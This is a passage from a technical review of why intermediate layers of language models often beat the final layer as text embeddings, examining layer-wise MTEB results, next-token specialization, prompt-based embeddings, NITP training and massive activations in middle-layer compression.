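Only classification trains a model on the embeddings. The other tasks compare embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity, so entries with larger values count more even if they are irrelevant to the task. Suppose an embedding has two entries, where the first encodes the topic and the second encodes something irrelevant on a larger scale. A query is embedded as (1, 3), a relevant text as (1, −3) and an irrelevant text as (−1, 3). The query's cosine similarity is −0.8 with the relevant text and 0.8 with the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant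 text ranks higher. A linear classifier could learn to ignore the second entry and identify the topic every time.

### Every layer on 32 tasks

*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) tested each layer of Pythia, Mamba and LLM2Vec on 32 MTEB tasks. Pythia is a decoder transformer. Mamba is a state-space model, which also reads from left to right but carries a running summary forward instead of using attention. LLM2Vec is a version of Llama 3 trained further to produce embeddings.

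| Model | Final layer | Best layer | Gain | Tasks where the final layer wasn't best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 49.8 | 53.3 | 3.5 | 96.6% |
| Mamba, 130 million | 46.9 | 50.9 | 4.0 | 100% |
| LLM2Vec, 8 billion | 64.7 | 66.8 | 2.1 | 100% |

(The 96.6% matches 28 tasks out of 29 but no whole number out of 32, so the Pythia row may leave out a few tasks.)

In their 2025 paper, Skean and colleagues extended the experiment to BERT and Llama 3. The 32 MTEB tasks were 10 of classification, 9 of sentence similarity, 6 of clustering, 4 of reranking and 3 of judging whether two texts match. Some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. The paper reports an absolute improvement of 2% to 16%, presumably in percentage points. It shows the scores by layer only as curves, without a table by model,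 so it is unclear which model gained 16 points, four times the largest average gain in the 2024 table. It also doesn't specify how the tokens were pooled for these tasks.

### How large the gain is

Neither paper describes choosing the layer using separate data. The best layer seems to be the one with the highest reported scores, so the gains are upper bounds, like the maximum gains that Odonnat and colleagues report.

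Another layer beat the final layer in nearly every task, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Pythia 410M has 24 layers. If they were all equally good and only chance separated their scores, the final layer would come first in about one task in 24, and another layer would still win 96% of the time.

The size of the gain is more informative. Suppose chance moves each layer's score on a task by half a point, independently of the other layers. The best of 24 equally good layers would then score about one point above the final layer. If the researchers picked the best layer for each task separately, the average gain over 32 tasks would still be about one point. If they picked one layer for all tasks, it would be less than 0.2. The paper doesn't make clear which they did, but chance probably doesn't explain most of a gain of 3.5 or 4 points. Errors in neighbouring layers also tend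 to be alike, which would make the gain from chance even smaller.

Even so, choosing a better layer matters less than choosing a better model. Pythia's best layer scored 11.4 points lower than the final layer of LLM2Vec, which is much larger and was trained to produce embeddings.

Batra and colleagues tested a method for choosing a layer without labels. They report how far the chosen layer was above the final one and how far it fell short of the best one. Adding the two gives the full advantage of the best layer, averaged over datasets and kinds of pooling:

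| Family of models | Advantage of the best layer |
|---|---|
| Decoders, multiple-choice questions only | 1.6 points |
| Encoders such as BERT | 3.0 |
| Models trained as sentence embedders | 4.5 |
| State-space, one model and eight results | 6.1 |
| Encoder-decoders such as T5 | 12.4 |

These figures are again based on the highest test scores. The advantage varied by task, from 1.2 points on multiple-choice questions to 11.1 on sentence similarity. The similarity figure is probably inflated by chance, because one of its two datasets, BIOSSES, has only 100 sentence pairs.

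### Why newer results differ

In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues tested nine newer language models and found that choosing both the layer and the module inside the block to read improved on the final layer substantially more than reading the residual stream at its best layer did. The fixed location they tried for language models was the output of a normalization layer inside the block at 60% depth, not the residual stream.

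Odonnat and colleagues' gains aren't directly comparable with those of Skean and colleagues, because Odonnat and colleagues used linear probes on classification tasks, while 22 of the 32 tasks in the 2025 paper compare embeddings directly. If late layers enlarge features that help predict the next token but are irrelevant to the task, they will do badly on direct comparisons, as in the example of the query. A trained probe can largely correct for this, so we would expect a smaller gain with probes even if the layers were equally affected in both experiments.

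However, the way a task is scored doesn't always change how scores vary across layers. Rizwan and colleagues ran MTEB tasks on every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with mean pooling. The curves had much the same shape for classification, which uses a trained probe, as for retrieval and sentence similarity, which don't. Scores rose at first, fell at around 40% to 60% depth and recovered near the top. They typically peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores generally rose but fluctuated.

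In these curves, as in Skean and colleagues' 2025 paper, the final layer is often not the best, but the weakest layers are roughly where that paper often found the strongest. Model size could be one reason. The exact figures for models without embedding training come from Pythia with 410 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million, while the Gemma 3 models have 12 billion. The models also differ in age and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The tasks differ too, since Rizwan and colleagues included retrieval and Skean and colleagues didn't.

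How the text is presented to the model may also matter. *ReverseEOL* (2026) studied 7-billion-parameter decoders with prompts that ask for a summary of the sentence, so that the vector used to predict the answer can serve as the sentence's embedding. It reports that on sentence similarity, the last layer was never the best for Llama 2, Mistral or Qwen2, while the second-to-last layer was usually the best or very close to the best. For Llama 2, the paper used layer 27 of 32, following earlier work. The best layers were mostly near the end even though none of these models had been trained to produce embeddings.

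Evidence for middle layers also comes from outside MTEB. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used Mistral-7B to encode the descriptions given to an image generator. Layer 15 gave better results than the input layer or either of the last two layers. But the last layer of T5, an older encoder-decoder model, did better than any single Mistral layer tested.

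### Training the final layer to be an embedding

LLM2Vec, which BehnamGhader and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns a decoder into an embedder in three steps:

1. Remove the restriction on attention, so that every token can attend to the whole text.
2. Hide some tokens and train the model to predict them, so that it learns to use the words that come later.
3. Run each text through the model twice, with different activations switched off at random, and use the two embeddings as a positive pair in a contrastive loss like SimCLR's.

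A supervised version of LLM2Vec adds training on labelled pairs of texts. The contrastive loss applies to the pooled vector of the final layer, which users keep instead of discarding as they would a projection head. Bringing the objective closer to the downstream task should improve the final layer, as in Bordes and colleagues' experiment with positive pairs.

Of the models Skean and colleagues tested, LLM2Vec gained the least from using an intermediate layer instead of the last, at 2.1 points, but a layer before the last was still best on every task. They used the unsupervised version, which was not trained on labelled pairs. Their 2024 table omits the original Llama 3, so we can't tell how much of the smaller gain is due to the contrastive training and how much to the model's size.

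Two later embedders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, provide stronger evidence that training moves the best layer towards the end. Rizwan and colleagues used last-token pooling for both and found that MTEB scores stayed flat or rose slowly through the middle layers, then increased sharply. The peak was again in the last few layers but not always in the final one. Instruction tuning, a milder kind of training, also acted mostly on the later layers. In the tests with distractors, ordinary and instruction-tuned models did about equally well up to mid-depth, and then the instruction-tuned models improved faster.

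Even after training, the embedders did not reliably separate paraphrases from distractors that changed only an attribute or a relation, such as a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside. They almost always succeeded when the distractor named a different person or place.

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested three embedders that also handle pictures, using late interaction, a method that compares the individual token vectors of two inputs as well as their pooled ones. The tests always took the pooled vector from the final layer and varied only the layer that supplied the token vectors. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 80.16 with token vectors from layer 20 of 28 and 80.10 with those from the final layer, a negligible difference. The 8-billion-parameter version did best at layer 28 of 36. In jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer scored 89.40, more than 2.5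 points above every intermediate layer.

This is better evidence about token vectors than about embeddings, because the pooled vector never changed and may have kept the scores high whatever the other layer contributed.

Earlier layers can keep a larger advantage after contrastive training if the pooling is different. For two embedders built on encoder-decoders, Batra and colleagues found that the best layer was typically at 83% depth with last-token pooling, but at only 8% with mean pooling. They had only 12 curves for each kind of pooling, and their probes were trained with labels. Still, contrastive training evidently doesn't make the final layer best for every way of using the model.

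### Removing the last layers

If the middle layers already contain most of the information an embedding needs, we should be able to remove the later layers and train the rest. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) tested this by removing the last layers of several language models before supervised training as embedders. Removing up to 31% of the layers had a negligible effect on quality, while removing up to 84% lowered quality more but still gave usable embedders.

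*GigaEmbeddings* (2025) describes a Russian embedding model built from a language model with the last 9 of its 36 blocks removed. On the Russian version of MTEB, this shortened model scored 69.1, and the full one scored 69.3.

These results differ from those taken at an intermediate layer of a finished embedder, because training adapted the shortened network to ending at an earlier layer. They show that a language model can be turned into an embedder without its last quarter of layers, but not that those layers do harm once trained. If they did, removing them should have improved GigaEmbeddings. Instead, its score fell by 0.2 points, while the number of blocks run on each text fell by a quarter.

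## Next-token specialization as an explanation

Removing the last quarter of a language model's layers barely reduces the quality of its embeddings, so those layers probably do something that embeddings don't need. The usual explanation is next-token specialization, the idea that late layers convert the model's representation of a text into a prediction of the next token, at the expense of everything else. The argument for this starts from the training loss, but it supports a weaker claim than the one people usually make.

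### What the loss requires of the final layer

Let h_t be the final layer's representation at position t, and let w_j be the row of the output head that belongs to token j. Leaving aside the normalization before the head, token j gets the score w_j · h_t, and the loss at position t is

L_t = −log [ exp(w_x · h_t) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t) ]

where x is the token that actually comes next. No attention module comes after the final layer, so no other position uses h_t, and h_t can affect the loss only through these scores. If the next token has the same probabilities in two contexts, the model can give both contexts the same h_t at no cost, however much they differ in other ways.

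The loss is also insensitive to many small changes in h_t. Its curvature along a direction v is the variance of w_j · v over tokens drawn from the predicted distribution. When the model is almost certain of the next token, this variance is close to zero in most directions, so h_t can move some way along them with little effect on the loss. In *NITP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a blind spot and argue that the loss constrains the final vector mainly along the directions of the correct token and a few likely alternatives.

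Unlike image GPT, language models usually compute far more next-token scores than the final vector has entries. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained computes 152,064 scores from 1,280 entries, so almost any change to the final vector changes some score. Keeping content that doesn't help with the prediction therefore usually makes the prediction worse, although the effect may be tiny.

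### Two reviews that break off at the same place

A positive film review might end "I loved it from start to", and a negative one "I hated it from start to". The next word is "finish" in both, but a sentiment probe on the last token's vector works only if that vector encodes whether the reviewer liked the film.

Suppose the final vector has two entries. The first is 1 if the text has to complete this idiom and 0 otherwise. The second is the verdict, +1 for praise and −1 for damnation. The vocabulary has three words, with these scores:

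- "finish": 8 × the first entry
- "superb": 2 × the second entry
- "dreadful": −2 × the second entry

In the favourable review, the model could keep the verdict or set it to zero. The table compares the loss after "from start to" with the loss earlier in the same review, right after "The acting was".

| Text so far | Next word | Loss with the verdict | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… from start to" | finish | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
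| "… The acting was" | superb | 0.14 | 1.10 |

After "The acting was", dropping the verdict raises the loss by almost 1. After "from start to", dropping it lowers the loss by about 0.002, because keeping it puts a little probability on words that don't fit. Training therefore pushes only very weakly toward dropping the verdict.

The model could also shrink the verdict to a tenth of its size. The loss would be only about 0.00001 higher than if the model removed the verdict, and a linear probe could still classify both reviews correctly if the noise were small enough. But the two vectors would be (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a search by cosine similarity would treat the reviews as near-duplicates.

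The next-token loss therefore allows the model to discard the verdict at some positions, and slightly favors doing so, but doesn't require it. Any damage to the embedding should depend on where the text ends, and should be worse when embeddings are compared directly than when a probe is trained on them. Mean pooling complicates this because the average also includes vectors from positions such as the one after "The acting was", where predicting the next word still requires the verdict.

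### Why earlier layers keep more

Suppose the damning review continues "from start to finish. I will". The next word is likely to be "never", and predicting it requires information about the review's verdict. Later positions can attend to the vectors of earlier tokens at every layer except the last. During training, prediction errors at "I will" can therefore change what the model stores at earlier positions in those layers, but they have no effect on the final-layer vector at "from start to".

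The training pressure to keep information for later use should weaken gradually with depth, because fewer blocks remain to use it. In a 32-layer model, a vector at layer 10 passes through 22 more blocks in which later positions can draw on it or on what the model computes from it, while a vector at layer 31 passes through only one.

This incentive applies to all the vectors of a text together. The model could leave the verdict at the word "hated" and never copy it to the last token, because "I will" can attend to "hated" directly. A probe on the last token would then do badly at every layer, but not because of specialization. The argument implies only that the verdict has to survive at some token in the earlier layers, which need not be the last one.

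### What late layers do

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared the same kind of network trained on language modelling, translation and filling in hidden words. A language model predicts each word from the top-layer vector of the word before it, while a translation model's encoder passes information from its top layer to a decoder, which makes the predictions. In the language model, information about the words already read faded towards the top as predictions of later words formed. The network that filled in hidden words first lost some information about each token's identity as it took in the context, then rebuilt it in the top layers. The training objective evidently affects what late layers hold, though the paper's comparison concerned information about the words themselves, not how useful each layer is for other tasks.

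Another approach is to read predictions out of layers that don't normally make any. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output head to an intermediate representation. Layers may encode the same content in different coordinates, so Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed the tuned lens, which first passes the representation through an affine map trained for that layer:

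softmax(W (A_l h + b_l))

A_l and b_l are chosen to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. With both methods, the readout generally gets closer to the final prediction in later layers. This shows a prediction forming, but neither lens measures what else a layer contains. For example, the verdict could stay fully readable while "finish" became more probable.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages of inference, based on the effects of deleting layers from language models and swapping neighbouring ones. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens, and the next ones build up features of the context. In roughly the second half, the model turns these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the distribution by removing features that no longer help. This final stage is close to what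 next-token specialization requires. But the stages are a hypothesis, and a probe may still be able to read a feature that no longer helps predict the next token.

### Recovering the text from one vector

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how much of the input text remains in the last token's vector. They trained a small network, the adapter, to convert that vector from one layer of a language model into 16 vectors that a second language model could accept as input. The second model, whose weights stayed frozen, then had to write out the original text. They trained a separate adapter for each layer on 640,000 Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others.

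The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The word score (ROUGE-1) measures how many words the original and the reconstruction share. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the reconstruction preserved the grammatical structure and topic. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Layer | Words | Structure | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
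| 20 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The text was easiest to recover around layers 10 to 15. The word score had a standard deviation of 0.23 across 1,000 passages, so the standard error of the average is about 0.007. The drop from 0.48 to 0.40 is therefore much too large to come from the choice of test passages. The second model also wasn't simply guessing plausible Wikipedia text. In a control experiment on another model, Zhao and colleagues paired each vector with an unrelated passage, and a similar score, based on the longest sequence of words in common, fell from 0.47 to 0.08.

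This fits the hypothesis. The late layers lost information about wording and grammar, but the topic score ended where it began, at 0.88. Sorting texts by topic shouldn't suffer much from a loss of wording. The decline in this experiment therefore poorly explains why middle layers do better at clustering or topic classification, even if the same mechanism causes both.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also did worse in their late layers, but in Gemma-7B the word score rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26 of 28, the latest layer tested. Its topic score was also highest there. Gemma-7B was also trained to predict the next token, so that objective alone doesn't make the input hard to recover near the end. None of these tests included the final layer, where the argument from the loss applies in full.

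### How far contexts merge in the final layer

The most extreme form of specialization would be neural collapse with next tokens as the classes. Every context followed by "finish", for example, would have the same final vector. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for this in transformers with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, which they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

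Full collapse can't occur over natural text, because the same context can precede different tokens. More than half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of these. The model has a single vector for this context, which can't lie at both the mean for contexts that precede a comma and the mean for contexts that precede something else.

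There are also too many tokens for the symmetrical arrangement of class means. With d entries per vector, at most d + 1 means can all be separated by equal and maximal angles. TinyStories uses 29,233 different tokens, and the widest model's vectors had 1,024 entries. Wu and Papyan also point to two less absolute obstacles, which are that some tokens are far more common than others and that training stops long before a language model's loss approaches zero.

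Even so, variation among contexts with the same next token fell as models got larger and trained for longer, and it fell together with the loss on new text. Some of this drop may be an artefact of how Wu and Papyan measured variation. They took Galanti and colleagues' ratio V and divided it again by the squared distance between the class means. Doubling every vector leaves V unchanged but cuts the new measure to a quarter, and the class means did get longer in wider and longer-trained models.

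Wu and Papyan avoided this problem with a second measure, how often the output head picked the token whose class mean was nearest to the vector. This agreement also increased with scale. They then trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Even at this fixed size, stronger grouping by next token went with better prediction. Agreement accounted for 49% of the variation in loss between the copies, while the measure of within-class variation accounted for 19%.

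This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that final-layer vectors increasingly reflect the next token. Wu and Papyan measured only the final layer and used no downstream tasks, so it remains open whether this grouping also makes the final layer worse than earlier layers for other purposes, as the second half claims.

### Making the next token a summary

If the final vector holds the information needed to predict the next token, we should be able to improve an embedding by changing what comes next. PromptEOL, which Jiang, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this without any training. It inserts the text into the template `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "`, so the next token should be a summary of the text. For the two film reviews, that token might be "superb" and "dreadful", so the vector used to predict it has to encode each reviewer's verdict.

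*ReverseEOL* reports scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on seven sentence-similarity datasets, with all embeddings taken from layer 27 of 32. The scores are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Pooling | Text alone | Text in the PromptEOL prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 31.9 | 74.9 |
| Mean of all tokens | 47.1 | 51.5 |

The prompt added 43 points with last-token pooling but only about 4 with mean pooling. The weights and the layer were the same throughout, and the improvement was concentrated in the one vector used to predict the summary. This is good evidence that the information in a late-layer vector depends on the token it is used to predict.

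The prompt also makes every text end in the same way, which is a confound because it would help even if the prompt asked for something irrelevant. Without the prompt, the last token might be a full stop in one sentence and a noun in another, and its vector partly reflects that difference. A prompt with a fixed ending that asked for the number of words in the sentence would separate the effect of the ending from the effect of the request, but *ReverseEOL* has no such control.

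Wording also matters more than the simple account suggests. Another prompt, which asks for "the representative word" for the sentence, should work equally well. It scored 68.7 with Llama 2 but only 59.6 with Mistral-7B, where PromptEOL scored 74.9.

In another comparison, prompts with more similar next-token predictions also produced more similar embeddings. PromptEOL and a variant that begins "After thinking step by step" shared 76% of their ten most probable next tokens, and their embeddings were very similar. When *ReverseEOL* reversed the sentence's word order, the overlap fell to 48% and the embeddings differed more. This is only a correlation, because reversing the words changes much more than the prediction.

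The layer-by-layer results fit the hypothesis less well. Even when the prompt asked for a one-word summary of the text, the last layer was never the best, though the second-to-last layer usually was or came close. If the last layer did badly only because the next token was unrelated to the text's meaning, these prompts should have made it perform as well as the other layers.

A narrower version of the hypothesis could explain this. The model has to choose a specific token, including its capitalization, so one text might lead to "superb" and its paraphrase to "excellent". If the last layer makes this choice, it would separate texts that the layer before it represents similarly. But these tests use cosine similarity without a trained probe, so a few large entries in the final vector that are unrelated to meaning could produce the same result. *ReverseEOL* cites earlier work to attribute the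 weakness to next-token prediction, and its own experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

*ReverseEOL* also points to a limit on embeddings that isn't due to specialization. Its method embeds the text once in normal order and once with the words reversed, then averages the two vectors, which gives each word access to context that causal attention would otherwise hide. With PromptEOL, this raised the similarity score from 74.9 to 78.7, although the reversed text alone scored only 71.3. Averaging two ordinary prompts, PromptEOL and the "step by step" variant, scored 76.8, slightly less than the variant alone. The gain from reversal appeared at every layer tested, so it doesn't explain why the last layer differs from the others.

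### Changing what the model trains on

A prompt changes the task of a finished model. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the pretraining loss, adding a second prediction that they call next implicit token prediction, or NITP. At each position, the model still predicts the next token from its final vector h_t. It also has to predict z_{t+1}, the vector that one of its own early layers computes for that next token in context. The added loss is

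1 − cos(P(h_t), z_{t+1})

P is a small projection head used only during training. The target comes from a layer about 20% of the way up the network, and the added loss adjusts only the prediction, not that layer. Without this restriction, training could make the layer easier to predict by making it less informative.

They trained pairs of models that differed only in this added loss. During ordinary training, the final vectors came to occupy fewer directions and to resemble one another more. With NITP, both changes were smaller. Zhang and colleagues then froze two 3-billion-parameter models, averaged the final layer's token vectors and tested them on 25 MTEB tasks:

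| Measure | Ordinary training | With NITP |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Retrieval and duplicate detection | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| All 25 tasks | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Next-token loss on new text | 2.006 | 2.006 |

The last row makes this result important because it shows that the two models predicted the next token equally well, even though one had more useful final representations. Next-token loss therefore doesn't determine how useful a final layer is for other tasks, which is consistent with the argument from the loss. A final layer can also hold more information than it usually does without predicting any worse, so good prediction doesn't require specialization.

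The comparison covers only the final layer. NITP may have improved every layer by a similar amount, in which case a middle layer would still beat the final layer by as much as before. Testing each model at every layer would show whether that gap shrank.

The experiments with other versions of the loss complicate the story. Zhang and colleagues compared them by average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding:

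| Added loss in the 3-billion-parameter model | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 21.1 |
| Predict the next token's vector at layer 4 of 17 | 23.6 |
| Predict the next token's vector at layer 8 | 21.2 |
| Predict the next token's vector at layer 14 | 22.2 |
| Match the current token's own vector at layer 4 | 18.8 |
| Push the vectors of different tokens apart | 20.8 |

Making the final layer preserve early content about the current token made results worse. Adding information about the next token improved them, so NITP works by giving the model a richer prediction target, not by protecting the information it already has about the text. In the review that breaks off at "from start to", the new target is an early layer's vector for "finish", which may or may not contain the review's verdict. Spreading the final vectors apart didn't help either, which suggests that their similarity isn't in itself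 the problem.

Zhang and colleagues chose an early target, arguing that meaning is richest in shallow layers and fades as the network specializes. Their own results don't show a steady decline, since layer 14 made a better target than layer 8. Skean and colleagues, whom they cite in support, often found the best layer near the middle of the network.

### Peaks without next-token prediction

Intermediate layers also give better representations than the final layer in many networks that never predict a next token, including encoders such as BERT, supervised image classifiers and Perception Encoder. Next-token prediction can't be the cause in these networks.

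A more general hypothesis is that late layers specialize in whatever the pretraining objective requires. This would cover BERT, whose top layers have to rebuild hidden tokens, and Perception Encoder, whose top layers have to produce one vector that matches a caption. The best evidence for this is still Bordes and colleagues' experiment with positive pairs, in which a new objective changed which layer was best. But the hypothesis can be made to fit almost any curve of performance across layers, because the objective and the task can be called different when the last layer does badly and similar when it does well. Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of that similarity that doesn't depend on the curve.

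The explanation also fits some decoders poorly. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 dropped in the middle layers and recovered near the top. If these models gradually converted meaning into a next-token prediction, scores would decline towards the end, so something else would have to explain the recovery.

Researchers could run a more direct test, modeled on the two reviews, without any new pretraining. They could cut off many reviews at points where the next word depends on the verdict and at points where it doesn't, then probe the last token's vector for sentiment at every layer. If next-token specialization is the cause, accuracy should fall in the late layers mainly at points like "from start to" and stay high at points like "The acting was". If it falls equally at both, the late layers are losing the verdict for some other reason.

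## Compression in the middle layers and massive activations

Compression in the middle layers might also explain why they score better than late layers, apart from any next-token specialization in the late layers. The middle layers may squeeze a text's vectors into a few directions, removing detail that downstream tasks don't need. The evidence comes from measures of how spread out a layer's vectors are, but in several language models a single token accounts for most of the apparent compression.

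### Entropy, curvature and typing errors

Skean and colleagues measured spread with matrix-based entropy. Put a layer's vectors in the rows of a matrix Z and compute the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair. The eigenvalues of K show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_i, and the entropy is

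S = −Σ p_i log p_i

If two directions have equal shares, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.056. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of directions, which is 2 in the first example and 1.06 in the second.

The rows can be the tokens of one text, which gives prompt entropy, or the averaged vectors of many texts, which gives dataset entropy. Skean and colleagues also used several other measures, none of which needs labels:

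- **Curvature** is the average angle by which the path from each token's vector to the next one turns.
- **InfoNCE** is the loss from SimCLR, applied to pairs of copies of a prompt with different random typing errors.
- **LiDAR** compares the scatter among copies of one prompt with the scatter between prompts.
- **DiME** compares the matrix-based entropy of true pairs of copies with that of random pairs.

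Across the layers of Pythia 410M, all of these measures were strongly associated with average task scores, most strongly DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest associations instead. But the Pythia correlations come from 24 layers of one model, and neighbouring layers are very similar. Any two quantities that change smoothly with depth and reverse direction near the middle will correlate, whether or not one affects the other.

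The direction of the correlations also fits poorly with the idea that good layers discard noise. Skean and colleagues report that every measure except InfoNCE correlated negatively with task scores. Lower entropy therefore went with better scores, as compression would suggest. But better scores also went with lower DiME and higher InfoNCE. Lower DiME means that the layer matched the two misspelled copies of a prompt less well, and so does higher InfoNCE if the reported values are losses, as defined. The better layers were therefore apparently less robust to typing errors.

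Prompt entropy in Pythia dips sharply in the middle layers, and later work calls this dip the compression valley. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and the curve for Mamba, a state-space model, is flatter than Pythia's. Both still have intermediate layers that beat their final ones on MTEB, so a network evidently doesn't need a compression valley to have its best layer before the end.

### One long vector is enough

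*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the valley to massive activations. These are extremely large values, often thousands of times the typical size, that appear in the vector of one token, usually the first. Many attention heads also direct most of their attention to this token, which is called an attention sink.

The proof that a massive activation lowers entropy is short. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest eigenvalue of K is the most squared length that the vectors can have along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes all of M, and the others contribute some fraction α of R, depending on how closely they align with it. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least

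M + αR

With c = M/R, its share of the total is at least

p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

The rest of the entropy is greatest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other directions. If there are r directions in all, this gives an upper bound:

S ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. The first has length 100 and the others have length 1. The first token then accounts for 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,099, and the entropy is 0.10 nats. The entropy of the other 99 tokens alone is log 99, or 4.60 nats, the maximum for 99 vectors, because they are as spread out as possible. The first token therefore makes the whole prompt look almost completely compressed.

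Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. The jump in the length of the first token's vector, the fall in entropy and the rise of attention sinks occurred together. Across models, the layer-to-layer change in this length had an average correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy. Results were similar on code, prose and other maths questions. They also found the pattern in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but ran each on only one prompt.

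In Pythia 410M, the bound almost equalled the measured entropy in the middle layers, and the alignment term αR was small compared with M. The close match confirms that the first token dominates, but we can infer little from it about the other tokens. Their share of the total squared length is so small that the entropy is close to zero however they are arranged.

The theorem also explains Gemma 7B. In this model, the first token's vector is long from the start, but the other tokens' vectors shrink in the middle layers, which raises the ratio c just as a longer first vector would.

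The dip's location within the block also fits this explanation. Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the normalized input to attention and in the outputs of the attention and feedforward modules. The sharp drop appeared after each module's output was added to the residual stream. Normalization gives every token's vector a similar length, so the first token can't dominate the normalized input. In the residual stream, its large values carry over from block to block.

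### What the dip says about content

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same start marker, that marker has the same vector in every text at a given layer. The marker then contains no information about the text, even though it produces most of the dip. Last-token pooling leaves its vector out of the embedding, and Odonnat and colleagues exclude start markers from their averages.

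Prompt entropy depends somewhat on content. As Skean and colleagues replaced more of a prompt's tokens with others from the same prompt, entropy fell sharply in Pythia's middle layers. But a low value alone doesn't show that the model has condensed a text's meaning.

To test cause and effect, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues kept the first token in place but prevented its massive activation. They set the feedforward module's contribution to that token to zero at the layer where the activation emerges. In Llama 3 8B, this is the first layer:

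| Measure in Llama 3 8B | Unmodified | With the contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the compressed layers | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads that use the first token as a sink | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of the first token's vector relative to the others | About 100 times | At most twice |

(The paper describes the entropy scale both as normalized and as bits. A normalized value of 0.5 would be half the maximum, but half a bit would still mean strong compression.)

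In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage. Blocking one stage reduced the compression, and blocking all of them eliminated it. The effect on attention sinks was less predictable, and in some models they persisted after the compression was gone.

These experiments show that massive activations cause the valley, but not that the valley improves the representations. The researchers didn't train probes on the modified models to see whether the middle layers lost their advantage, which would be needed to show that. They also didn't recompute the entropy of an unmodified model without the first token. This would be a simpler way to see how compressed the other tokens are, because blocking the activation also changes what every later layer computes.

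### Mixing, compressing and refining

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place massive activations in a broader theory of how decoders process text, with three phases:

| Depth | Attention | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20%, mixing | Spread over many tokens | No token dominates |
| 20–85%, compressing | Mostly on the first token | The first is far longer than the rest |
| 85–100%, refining | On the token itself or specific nearby ones | Lengths become more similar again |

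Each head's attention weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to some token. When it attends to the first token, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because that token's value vector is close to zero. Using the first token as an attention sink therefore lets heads stop mixing tokens, which may keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike. In the last phase, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector no longer dominates, and heads attend to particular tokens to refine the prediction.

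The theory is meant to explain why the best layer depends on the task. Linear-probe accuracy on four question-answering datasets and one sentence-sentiment dataset peaked at 25% to 75% depth. Next-token predictions, read from each layer with the logit lens, kept improving up to the final layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, also measured with the logit lens, stayed flat until about 40% to 60% depth in the larger models and then rose. The tuned lens gave much the same pattern on these questions.

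The compressing phase matches the best layers only loosely, because it covers about two thirds of the network. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so compression can't easily explain why one layer performs better than another. Rizwan and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 are even harder to reconcile with the theory, because scores dipped in the middle layers.

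The probes may also exaggerate the decline in late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data, with the same learning rate at every layer. Ordinary token vectors get much longer in the second half of the network, so one learning rate may not suit all layers. Standardizing the features and tuning the learning rate at each layer would show how much of the decline remains.

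The dip in prompt entropy therefore mostly reflects one token rather than the text's content. Massive activations could still improve the middle layers' representations indirectly, by limiting how much the tokens mix. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the existing evidence only shows that massive activations and better representations tend to occur in the same part of the network.

### Counting dimensions instead

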